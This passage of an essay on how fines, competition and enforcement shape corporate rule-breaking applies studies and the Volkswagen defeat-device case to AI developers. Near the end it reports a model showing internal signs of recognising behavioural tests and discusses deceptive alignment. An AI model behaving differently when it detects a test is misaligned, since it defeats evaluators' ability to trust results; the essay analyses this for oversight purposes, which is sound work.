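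Shimshack and Ward used a statistical model to estimate how a fine changed the probability of violations, controlling for inspections, mill size, economic conditions and regulators' tendency to target mills with poor compliance. One additional fine reduced the probability of a violation at mills across the state by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation for toughness. The fined mill improved only slightly more than other mills in the state, and the difference was not statistically significant. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

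These effects are surprisingly large for fines that averaged only about $2,700 per violation across the 423 violations in the data. The mills may have feared other consequences, such as bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator, or taken the fine as a sign that more would follow. The size of the fine mattered less than whether there was one, since making it 1% larger reduced violations by only about 0.11%.

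The 64% reduction was also from a low starting point, since only around 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, and the estimate is based on two dozen fines. More importantly, the regulator already had the mills' discharge figures. Employees could go to prison for falsifying them, and Shimshack and Ward found no evidence of strategic misreporting. The mills were mainly uncertain about whether the regulator would act on a violation it knew about. An AI developer that skips a test may leave no comparable record, so a fine on a competitor could lead it to hide its breaches better instead of stopping them.

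Firms can also respond to a rival's fine by taking its customers. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017) studied several hundred large American manufacturers subject to the Clean Water Act. After a penalty, pollution fell at other plants under the same state regulator, even in different industries. But it rose at plants in the same industry and area that answered to a different regulator, probably because the penalised plant produced less and its competitors produced and polluted more. By a rough calculation, this increase offset as much as 70% of the spillover benefit within a state. A similar effect seems plausible in AI, where leading developers answer to different governments. A fine in one country leads every developer there to expect enforcement, but its main effect abroad may be to give competitors a chance to catch up.

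Penalties can deter other firms only if managers hear about them. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) asked 233 American firms about a "signal case", a severe penalty against another company in the same industry. Only 42% could identify the case, but 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said they had taken steps to improve compliance after hearing about one.

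Most of these firms were already complying for other reasons. Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty usually reassured them that compliance was not foolish and reminded them to check their procedures, without making them more afraid of punishment. That reassurance is especially valuable in a race, where a firm may take care only if it is confident that its rival will too, and seeing a cheat punished can provide some of that confidence.

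Compliant firms may also do more than the law requires. In other research, Shimshack and Ward found that enforcement led plants to reduce pollution further below the legal limit. Discharges vary from month to month, so a plant that wants to avoid an accidental violation needs a margin of safety. Developers might likewise test more than a rule requires if they cannot predict exactly what a model will do.

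### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a 10-shekel fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. We can add guilt to the formula by letting d stand for all the downsides of a breach other than official punishment. A breach is then worthwhile when g + V > d + p × F. If a parent would have paid 15 shekels to avoid the guilt, and the fine replaced it with a charge of 10, lateness became more attractive. Removing the charge did not bring the guilt back. Another possibility is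 that parents had imagined a worse penalty, and came late more often once they learned from the fine that the centres would do nothing more.

Many firms comply for reasons that belong in d. Managers may think they have a duty to obey the law, or want to protect the company's "licence to operate", meaning its acceptance by neighbours, customers, staff and officials. Becker's theory allows for this, because he expected people who became more law-abiding to offend less at any given level of punishment. But if d is large, the threat of a penalty may explain very little of a firm's compliance, and treating a conscientious firm like a criminal could weaken its sense of duty.

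Small fines can reduce violations, despite the day-care result. The mills also paid modest fines, and violations fell across the state. But the mills already faced legal limits, and a fine was a sign that the regulator was willing to enforce them, possibly with a harsher penalty next time. The parents faced only a fixed charge, with no threat of anything worse. A developer is more likely to treat a fine as a price if it can predict the amount, pay it easily and carry on as before. Competition increases that temptation by raising V, so a firm that complied out of duty when competition was weak may need the threat of a penalty when it intensifies.

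### Escalating sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe how a regulator can punish firms that treat fines as a price and still avoid antagonising those that comply willingly. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, and most cases end there. If a firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts complying, the regulator becomes more lenient again.

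A conscientious firm that made a mistake never faces the harsher sanctions, so the regulator does not damage the firm's goodwill. A calculating firm cannot simply pay fines and keep breaking the rules, because each fine brings it closer to a worse punishment. Losing its licence would also take away its market position, which a fine leaves intact. The threat of the harshest sanctions makes the regulator's initial persuasion more effective, provided that the firm believes the regulator would carry it out.

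The reviews of corporate deterrence give this idea some support. Simpson and colleagues found that combining several kinds of measures had a small but statistically significant deterrent effect on both individuals and companies. Schell-Busey and Simpson (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 estimates from 58 studies and also found that mixtures worked most consistently. They compare this result to responsive regulation and suggest that regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element may also have a substantial effect. But authorities can combine measures without escalating from one to the next, as a pyramid requires. The company-level average for mixtures in the earlier review also came from only six estimates, all from studies that compared firms at one point in time, so the evidence that escalation itself causes firms to comply is weak.

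A regulator that always starts gently also has trouble when developers are racing and the risks are catastrophic. A developer may win the race while the regulator is still sending warning letters, and there may be no second chance after a disaster. One answer is to let the regulator skip steps when a breach could be catastrophic and halt a release while it investigates. It would still be patient about late paperwork, but would act quickly if a safeguard against biological weapons were missing. This requires an authority that can learn about breaches quickly and stop a company, and the White House accord provides neither ability.

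## Measured effects of competition on rule-breaking

If having rivals increases what a firm gains by breaking rules, firms with more rivals should break them more often. Economists have looked for this pattern among vehicle-inspection stations, credit rating agencies and Chinese manufacturers, and in online experiments. Most of the studies found it, but the effects are often small, and in some markets competition improved conduct.

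The effect of competition on rule-breaking is hard to measure because competitive markets differ from others in many ways. A city garage has more rivals than a rural one, but its customers also drive different cars. Causation can also run the other way, since a market where cheating is profitable may attract new firms. Official records are a poor guide because they include only detected misconduct. If regulators inspect crowded markets more closely, those markets will have more recorded offences even if their firms are just as honest. The main field studies therefore infer misconduct from statistical patterns, which requires its own assumptions.

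### How cheating could spread without greed

Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. Suppose a factory owner dislikes employing children and will give up some profit to avoid it. A rival hires children, which lowers its costs, and then cuts its prices. The owner now earns less and can afford to give up less profit to avoid child labor. If profits were thin to begin with, the owner has to copy the rival or close.

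In Shleifer's account, bribery spreads most easily when it lowers a firm's costs. A firm that bribes an official to reduce its customs bill has no reason to report the bribe, and neither does the official. But when a firm has to pay a bribe for a permit it was already entitled to, its costs rise and it has a reason to complain. Shleifer also applies the argument to competition for investors. During the technology bubble, some young companies paid their running costs by issuing shares, and exaggerating their earnings could help them survive.

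Shleifer thinks moral pressure works best on firms with profits to spare, and that governments often fail to stop practices that cut costs. But he expects competition to improve conduct eventually, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour and law enforcement. His essay supports this with examples rather than measurements, and the long-run benefit would come too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

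Later theory is less pessimistic. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) finds that intense competition does not necessarily crowd out ethics, though it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. Thanassoulis (2023) models which kinds of misconduct can survive in markets with few or many firms.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations therefore cannot compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and losing a driver may also mean losing years of repair work.

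*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It compared pass rates by the number of other stations within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the area and year. Each extra station nearby raised the chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, each extra station led to passes for slightly more than one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

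Garages with rivals might have higher pass rates because they do better repairs rather than because they cheat. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked whether competition raised pass rates more where cheating was easier or more useful.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All cars and stations | +0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
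| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

The comparison between older and newer cars is the most convincing. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets indicators that become ready again only after the car has been driven some distance. The rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on later models, so the older cars were easier to pass fraudulently, whereas better repairs would have helped both groups.

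Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, so a station gained little by cheating for them. New stations had few loyal customers and could not offer an introductory discount, and about three-quarters of them closed within two years.

Another check, on stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, worked less well. These stations have no customers to lose, so nearby rivals should not affect their pass rates. As Bennett and colleagues expected, the rates did not rise with the number of nearby rivals, but the estimates imply that they fell by about 0.8 percentage points per rival. Crowded areas may therefore differ in ways that the controls missed.

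Local competition also seems to explain only a small part of the cheating. Earlier research on tailpipe tests, which are easier to manipulate, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Stations with no close rival could still lose customers to one further away. Stations cheated despite a real threat of punishment. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

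### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Borrowers pay for the grades and want them to be high, while investors use them for free. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business. Then a third, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

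Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Bo Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to estimate how the older agencies responded. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, S&P's ratings of firms were higher by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for one firm in five. With controls for each firm's finances and permanent characteristics, the estimate fell to one firm in nine and was only weakly significant.

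The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, firms with low "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with good ratings when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is reputation. An honest rating may annoy a paying customer today, but it protects the agency's reputation and therefore its future income. A new competitor reduces that future income, so the reputation is worth less. Unlike Shleifer's mechanism, this one does not require the agency to become poorer or copy a rival's cheating, only to expect less reward for staying honest.

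The finding is disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relationship between Fitch's share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved features of industries. Becker and Milbourn had controlled for permanent differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's growth and industry profits or borrowing. However, other conditions that changed within an industry could still have affected both Fitch's share and the ratings.

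Evidence from government credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have been relatively lenient, so S&P and Moody's did not simply copy it. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

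### Hidden profits in China

Firms can also compete using money they should have paid in tax. *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, by Cai, Liu and Xiao, studies more than 20,000 large and medium-sized Chinese industrial firms from 1995 to 2002. In their model, a firm that hides profit has more to invest, and when competition is intense, a firm loses more if it invests less than its rivals.

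Cai and colleagues could not observe hidden profit directly, so they estimated each firm's profit by subtracting the value of its inputs from the value of its output, and examined how closely reported profit tracked the estimate. The link was weaker in competitive industries. A firm in an industry one standard deviation more competitive than average reported up to 18% less profit than an otherwise identical firm in an average industry. Firms with higher tax rates or worse access to finance also hid more profit.

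These results assume that competition does not change the relationship between the two measures of profit for some innocent reason, such as how firms time their sales. Cai and colleagues tested this assumption at length. The published version of the research, *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Cai and Liu, 2009), added evidence from policy changes outside firms' control and again found more tax avoidance in competitive markets. But firms can reduce their tax legally, so these results do not measure lawbreaking alone.

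### Forty-five experiments on one question

Experimenters can assign competition at random, which is rarely possible in field studies. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then ran 45 of the designs at once, randomly dividing 18,123 participants among them.

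In one design, participants earned £0.10 for every puzzle they reported solving. Those in the competitive version earned another £0.70 if they reported solving more than a randomly chosen stranger did, and the experimenters measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, some participants first competed for a £10 bonus, and the experimenters measured how much everyone then gave to charity.

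Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, with a Cohen's d of −0.086 (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups divided by the typical variation among individuals, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. However, the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

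If sampling error is included, 95% of single experiments like these would produce a result between −0.477 and 0.308. Recruiting more participants would not narrow this range much, because even an unlimited number would leave a range from −0.415 to 0.246. One striking experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. A famous example is an experiment in which people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone.

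In 26 of the designs, participants' moral choices affected their chances of winning, as a developer's choices do in a race. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these designs and the others, but had too few designs to rule one out. The participants were individuals playing against strangers for small sums, so the average effect cannot be used to predict how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

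### Where competition improved conduct

Competition can also let customers punish misconduct by switching to a rival. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. They were also more likely to link executives' pay to environmental and social goals. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their product markets afterward, but the effect was significant only for firms that faced competition. This works only when customers find out about the misconduct and care about it.

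Competition has improved some financial assessments too. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that insurance companies' ratings became more informative after S&P challenged the only established agency. They also cite positive effects of competition among equity analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares. Investors who use that advice pay for it indirectly, and short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. A bond, by contrast, may not mature until 20 years after an agency first rates it.

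### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Competition seems most likely to weaken a norm when breaking it benefits customers or does not harm them, when customers cannot judge the quality the norm protects, and when the authorities rarely catch offenders. How far these conditions hold in AI depends on the norm.

Customers gain from some breaches by AI developers. They get a new model earlier if the developer skips a safety test, and they may get a better one if it trains on pirated books. Other people bear most of the harm. But customers rarely ask for these breaches, whereas a driver with a faulty car may look for a lenient garage. A developer is more like a Chinese manufacturer that hides profit, because both gain resources they can use against rivals, whether money or time. When a developer trains on customers' conversations without permission, the customers are the victims, so competition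 could strengthen the norm against this if they found out and could easily switch.

Buyers can judge a model's speed and usefulness within days, but they cannot see how carefully the developer tested it for help with biological weapons. A disaster may be rare and distant, like a default on a highly rated bond, so a developer can keep an undeserved good reputation for years. Reliability is easier to judge because customers soon notice a model that keeps failing.

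Breaches of most safety norms can easily go undetected. New York inspected its garages and could close them, yet many still appear to have cheated. The White House accord gives no regulator the power to inspect developers or shut them down. The EU can fine developers, however, and embedded evaluators may discover breaches that outsiders would miss. Breaking data norms is sometimes riskier for developers because authors can sue over some breaches.

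None of these studies measured a contest to be first, and their effect sizes should not be applied to AI. New York's garages sold nearly identical tests at a fixed price, which left them few honest ways to compete. AI developers can cut prices or build better products, so they may feel less pressure to cheat, but they also have far more to gain from getting ahead.

Differences between firms may be a better guide than the averages. New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, which suggests that a newcomer trying to catch up with the leading AI developers may be the first to drop a costly norm. Shleifer also argues that a company with little profit to spare will find it harder to keep principles that cost money. Large revenues do not remove that pressure if spending grows as fast.

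## Emissions cheating in the car industry

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. The cars passed in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* puts the reported number worldwide at 11 million.

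Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed on a statement of facts with the US Department of Justice, so we know much more about who decided to cheat and why than we do for New York's garages.

### How the software recognised a test

Regulators usually test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but manufacturers then know exactly what a test looks like.

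Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how the cheating software operated by studying technical documents and 926 versions of the code that controls diesel engines. They found a potential defeat device, meaning a mechanism that weakens emissions controls in normal driving, in 406 of them. A typical later version worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software checked air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Almost any journey met these conditions, so the car normally began in its clean mode.
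2. The software then tracked how far the car had travelled and how long it had been moving.
3. It compared the distance with upper and lower limits for that moment. It held up to seven pairs of limits, several of which closely matched official tests.
4. Once the car had strayed outside all seven at some point, it could not be taking any of those tests, and the software switched to road mode.

The software did not need to be very accurate. If it misidentified a road journey as a test, the car ran cleanly for longer. The company risked exposure only if the software failed to recognise a test.

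In clean mode, the engine could send more exhaust gas back through its cylinders. This lowers NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the filter that traps it. New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue* similarly describes one mode as giving the best NOx results on the test bench and the other as giving the best soot results on the road.

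The larger 3.0-litre engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water. Their software injected less of it in normal driving than in emissions tests.

### The decision to cheat

New American standards required manufacturers to cut NOx emissions by 88% to 95%, depending on the type of vehicle, and took full effect with 2007 models. Selling diesels in the United States was an important strategic goal for Volkswagen. In 2006, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for that market when their supervisors realised that it could not both meet the new limits and attract enough customers.

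A BMW diesel later met the limits in independent road tests, so meeting them was technically possible, but it was hard to do without making the car less attractive. A larger AdBlue tank would have taken up trunk space, and using the fluid properly would have required more frequent service visits. According to *VW Diesel Crisis*, when Volkswagen later offered a repair for some of its cars, it expected fuel economy to fall by up to 2 miles per gallon. Software was much cheaper. Volkswagen said that its staff had met their targets within the software budget and without involving their superiors (Mays, *VW CEO Learned of Diesel Emissions Tests in May 2014*).

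The statement of facts contradicts part of that account, because it shows that supervisors were involved early on. The engineers borrowed the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it in its current form. Others objected that autumn and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in about November, he told the engineers to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a contentious meeting in October 2007.

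In 2012, parts began to fail in cars on the road. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in clean mode too long, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors, and each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software.

The engineers then reversed the design so that the car started in road mode and switched to clean mode when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they had the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, because the wheel stays still on a dynamometer. Some employees objected again, but a supervisor approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen also installed the new software in older cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

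Volkswagen has maintained that employees below its management board made the 2006 decision and that no board member knew of it for many years. The company stands to benefit from that account. If it is true, managers who had a product to deliver chose to cheat, and shareholders paid for it a decade later.

### How outsiders found it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had heard that some European diesels passed emissions tests but polluted heavily in use. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. Two of the three cars they tested were Volkswagens, and these emitted up to about 40 times the NOx limit.

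Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The following month, staff gave a supervisor a presentation that included the possible fines per car. Supervisors chose to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. Deterrence has a weakness once a firm has already broken a rule, because confessing makes punishment almost certain while staying silent leaves some chance of escaping it.

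The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, asked increasingly detailed questions and ran its own tests. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In March 2015, Audi employees assured the board that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the same problem, and the board approved the new models the next day.

Regulators then threatened to withhold approval for Volkswagen's 2016 models, which it could not sell without a certificate. On 18 August, supervisors approved a script for continuing to deceive regulators. The next day, an employee ignored his instructions and told California officials that the cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September.

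The threat to withhold approval put more pressure on Volkswagen than the prospect of fines had, because it immediately affected the company's next product. But the threat led to more lying at first, and the cover-up ended only when one employee disobeyed. As the company prepared to confess, other employees destroyed documents.

### What earlier penalties had taught manufacturers

Volkswagen's emissions cheating followed more than thirty years of similar cases. In 1973 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices, and the company paid $120,000 the following year. General Motors later designed some Cadillacs to treat the air conditioning being on as a sign of real driving, because official tests took place with it off.

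The largest case before Volkswagen's involved seven makers of heavy truck engines. According to the EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement*, they had sold 1.3 million engines that passed the official test but turned off emissions controls during highway driving, producing up to three times the current level of NOx. In 1998, they agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties, then a record for an environmental violation, and to spend more than $1 billion in total.

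Dividing the amounts reported by the Congressional Research Service and the EPA by the number of vehicles gives a better idea of what these cases cost.

| Case | Vehicles or engines | Penalty for each | Total cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 1974 | 25,000 | $5 | $5 |
| General Motors, 1995 | 500,000 | $22 | $90 |
| Honda, 1998 | 1.6 million | $8 | $167 |
| Seven truck-engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | $64 | over $770 |
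| Volkswagen, 2016–17 | 590,000 | $7,300 | over $32,000 |

The total for the truck engines overstates the punishment, because much of the money went towards meeting future emissions standards 15 months early. The law allowed far larger penalties, up to $37,500 by 2009 for each car sold without a valid certificate, but manufacturers usually negotiated smaller ones. The government once sought $58 billion from Toyota for environmental violations and settled for terms that included a $34 million penalty.

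Detection was also slow. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998) reported that some of the truck engines had been on sale since 1988. The EPA found the problem only in 1997, when it tested an engine itself, according to an announcement reposted by Diesel Duck. Even in 2015, the agency tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory.

A manager in 2006 could therefore reasonably have expected many years of sales before a fairly cheap settlement. If proper equipment cost $500 a car and a settlement cost $770 a vehicle, as it did for the truck engines, cheating would have saved money unless the chance of punishment exceeded 65%. At $32,000 a vehicle, that threshold falls to less than 2%. A penalty that large might have deterred Volkswagen, but it came only after the company had cheated.

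The truck-engine makers also disputed the government's account, denying that they had broken the law and saying the EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*. The government alleged that the companies had not adequately disclosed the designs. If the manufacturers were right, other firms may have learned that the EPA would tolerate a practice for years before punishing it. One of the seven manufacturers, Cummins, paid a $25 million penalty in 1998 and later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in other engines, as Local News Matters reported.

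### Competition, collusion and other causes

The truck-engine case looks like a norm spreading among rivals. If one manufacturer saves its customers fuel by switching off emissions controls on the highway, an honest competitor is left selling a less fuel-efficient engine. But no document in the 1998 settlements is comparable to Volkswagen's statement of facts, so we do not know whether the companies copied one another or found the same loophole separately.

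Volkswagen was also trying to catch up, like New York's newest garages, which were the most sensitive to competition. It had almost 4% of the American market in 2014, and Betts, in *The Machine That Knew When It Was Watched*, describes its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, as determined to overtake Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. However, Volkswagen was already one of the world's largest carmakers and could afford to comply. It could also have sold fewer diesels in America, or none. BMW wanted the same customers, and its car passed the road test, so competition did not force every maker in that market to cheat.

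Other European diesels also exceeded NOx limits on the road. Contag and colleagues found that software in the Fiat 500X reduced one form of exhaust cleaning 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, several minutes after Europe's standard laboratory test would have ended. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, but the software used a timer and did not need to detect one.

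Such methods may have spread through a shared supplier rather than by rivals copying each other. A supplier can spread a practice even between companies that rarely compete. Volkswagen and Fiat both bought their engine computers from Bosch, and Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written both defeat devices, which the carmakers then enabled.

Some carmakers also cooperated to limit how well they cleaned their exhaust. In *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had illegally colluded on AdBlue exhaust-cleaning systems from June 2009 to October 2014. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, as DieselNet reported, so each knew the others would not try to win customers by cleaning more than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen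 and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

*Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why firms would need an agreement to fit small tanks when each might gain by doing so alone. A company with an unusually small tank invites the regulator's suspicion and may be the only one to pay a penalty. If every company fits a small tank, each faces a lower expected penalty. An earlier draft of the study estimated that collusion reduced the companies' expected penalties by at least €188 million to €976 million.

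Smaller tanks also left more trunk space and cost less to make, so buyers and manufacturers gained. But Ale-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the extra pollution made society as a whole €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off. The people who breathed the exhaust had no part in the sales, and more competition to clean it might have helped them.

The cartel began more than two years after the 2006 meeting, so it cannot explain Volkswagen's original decision. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that the Commission did not decide whether the cars broke emissions limits. The same firms could also compete for customers on price and trunk space while colluding against regulators by agreeing not to compete on clean exhaust.

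Company culture is another possible cause of the cheating at Volkswagen. Betts describes a company that punished dissent and reports that more than forty people knew about the software at various times. Supervisors also repeatedly overruled engineers, which supports this view. But culture does not explain defeat devices in general well, since very different companies have used them since the 1970s.

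Weak supervision probably made cheating easier in Europe. European regulators tested new cars against the limits but had no equivalent of the American programme for testing cars already in use. Yet Volkswagen wrote its software to pass tests under the stricter American standards. Stricter limits make compliance more expensive, which increases the incentive to cheat unless regulators also become more likely to catch it.

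### What changed afterwards

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its testing. It began testing every 2015 and 2016 diesel car on the American market, and by early November it had accused Volkswagen of cheating with its 3.0-litre engines too. Only months earlier, Audi had satisfied California's regulator with false assurances. The EPA uncovered this second fraud by using tests unfamiliar to the manufacturers, without any change in the legal penalties.

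Europe went further by testing cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment. The requirement applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. At first, a diesel could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, and the EU later reduced that allowance. Roadside measurements have since found far lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the new system than from earlier ones. The laboratory limit had stayed the same, so it cannot explain the improvement. But manufacturers also had the Volkswagen penalties in mind, so it is hard to say how much the road test achieved by itself.

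Volkswagen's American settlements included $14.7 billion over the 2.0-litre cars, mostly to buy them back, then a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion for civil claims. The company had to accept an independent monitor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, prosecutors had indicted six executives and employees by January 2017. James Liang, an engineer who had helped refine the software, received a 40-month prison sentence.

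German courts moved much more slowly. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison. Betts reported in 2026 that Winterkorn's trial was still paused because of his health. Drivers' claims against several other carmakers, which deny cheating, went to trial in London only in October 2025. Someone deciding today whether to approve a defeat device would know that managers can go to prison for it, but that this may take almost twenty years.

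### Similarities and differences with AI

An AI model may also behave differently during a test. Betts compares Volkswagen's software with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. On 7.6% of turns in behavioural tests, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model was representing the situation as a test, often when its output did not mention this.

Betts goes too far in calling both cases "deceptive alignment". The term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and recognising a test does not prove that. No one programmed Anthropic's model to cheat, and the company published its findings before releasing the model more widely. The comparison is still useful because, if a model can tell that it is being tested, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, even if the developer is honest.

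Like carmakers, AI developers also supply many of the test results themselves. Volkswagen sent the EPA its own results with a signed statement that the cars complied, and regulators approved the cars on that basis. Outsiders exposed the fraud when they measured the cars in conditions Volkswagen had not prepared for. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed the software, told UC San Diego that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

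Outsiders can also test a released AI model in unexpected ways, but they have no equivalent of the NOx limit to judge the results against. The West Virginia researchers didn't need access to Volkswagen's code because everyone agreed on what to measure and how much was allowed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for requiring government approval of frontier AI, identifies the lack of specific, demonstrable requirements and of reliable experiments for checking them as major obstacles. A developer whose model behaves badly outside the laboratory can therefore dispute whether the behaviour is dangerous enough to count as a breach.

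AI models are also harder to inspect than engine software. Once Contag and colleagues knew what to look for, they could search hundreds of versions of the engine code for the time and distance limits used to detect an emissions test. A neural network stores what it has learned across billions of numbers, so an inspector cannot search it for a line of code that detects a test.

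## Falling lending standards before the 2008 crisis

Subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor or short credit histories, grew from 9% of new American mortgage lending in 2000 to 20%, or $600 billion, in 2006, according to *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009). Bankers had long accepted the norm that lenders should check whether borrowers can repay. During the boom many lenders checked less, and some accepted whatever income the borrower stated.

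Much of this loosening was public, unlike Volkswagen's software. Lenders advertised loans that required little paperwork, and anyone could read the terms. But many loans were also described falsely, so lenders were breaking the norm as well as changing it.

### From borrower to investor

A borrower often went to a broker, who found a lender. The lender made the loan and soon sold it to a securitiser, typically an investment bank, which pooled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. A rating agency graded the bonds, and investors bought them. The share of subprime lending that went through this process rose from less than 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006, according to Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*

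| | Gain from more loans | Loss if borrowers defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | A home, or cash from refinancing one | The home and any money put into it |
| Broker | A fee for each loan | Usually none |
| Lender | Fees, and a profit on each sale | Unsold loans, and any it had to buy back |
| Securitiser | A margin on each pool of loans | Loans and bonds it still held |
| Rating agency | A fee from the securitiser for rating the bonds | Reputation, some years later |
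| Investor | Interest | Most of the loss on the bonds |

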